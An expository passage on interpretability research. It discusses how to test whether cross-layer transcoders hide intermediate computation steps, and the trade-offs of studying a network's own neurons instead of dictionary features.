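Removing a first-layer neuron can't show whether the second layer uses its output, because the neuron's contribution disappears either way. We have to hide the first layer's output from the second layer only, and leave it in the stream for everything after that. In the XOR network with inputs 1, −1, 1 and −1, the second-layer neuron normally receives $1+1-1 = 1$. With the first layer's output hidden, it receives −1 and switches off, so the network has two steps, contrary to the CLT.

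If the contribution disappears, the second layer could still be just amplifying or relaying what it reads. The researchers suggest comparing the directions in which the two layers write. They consider nearly perpendicular directions unambiguous evidence of separate steps. That seems too strong, because relaying would also produce nearly perpendicular directions.

It helps to find inputs on which the first step happens but the second shouldn't. In the XOR network, if a and b differ but c and d are equal, e or f is active and i is 0. A layer that only amplified or relayed e and f would still write something, but the second layer writes nothing, so it must be combining them with other information.

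The test is harder to run on a language model, where the intermediate feature has no labelled direction. For the Copenhagen prompt, we could subtract the contribution of the per-layer transcoders' Denmark latents from the input of the next MLP, then measure how much that MLP adds to the Copenhagen feature. If it adds less than before, the exchange is real and the CLT has left it out. If it adds just as much, the result is less clear, because other latents or the reconstruction error may hold enough of the Denmark feature for the exchange to continue. Replacing Denmark's contribution with one from a similar prompt about another country would also be safer than deleting it.

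### Reading the neurons instead

These doubts arise because a dictionary is a second model trained to imitate the network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers should study a network's own neurons and circuits directly. An MLP neuron reads from one layer and adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so it can't skip a layer as a CLT latent can.

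In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap answered some of the usual objections to neurons. Working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, they studied what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If that holds generally, we could often tell that two layers write the same feature by comparing their neurons' output vectors, without first training a cross-layer dictionary. This result is hard to reconcile with the drift seen in crosscoders, though a crosscoder's decoder vectors also include whatever else tends to be present when a latent is active.

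Neurons can also reveal intermediate steps. Arora and colleagues traced how a model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and found neurons they could steer for the steps in between. A CLT's training objective favors collapsing this kind of two-step circuit. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that in late layers, the most active neurons alone matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as a full transcoder did.

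Neurons are less suited to very specific features. In the same work, the researchers looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder latent was active on the right phrase in its top example 75.6% of the time, and the best neuron almost never was. Neel Nanda doubts that reading neurons one at a time can guarantee a complete picture. He worries that a neuron with an innocent meaning could be part of something quite different in combination with others, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. If a feature is spread over neurons in layers 8 and 9, the graph will show those neurons separately, and a researcher still has to work out that they belong together.
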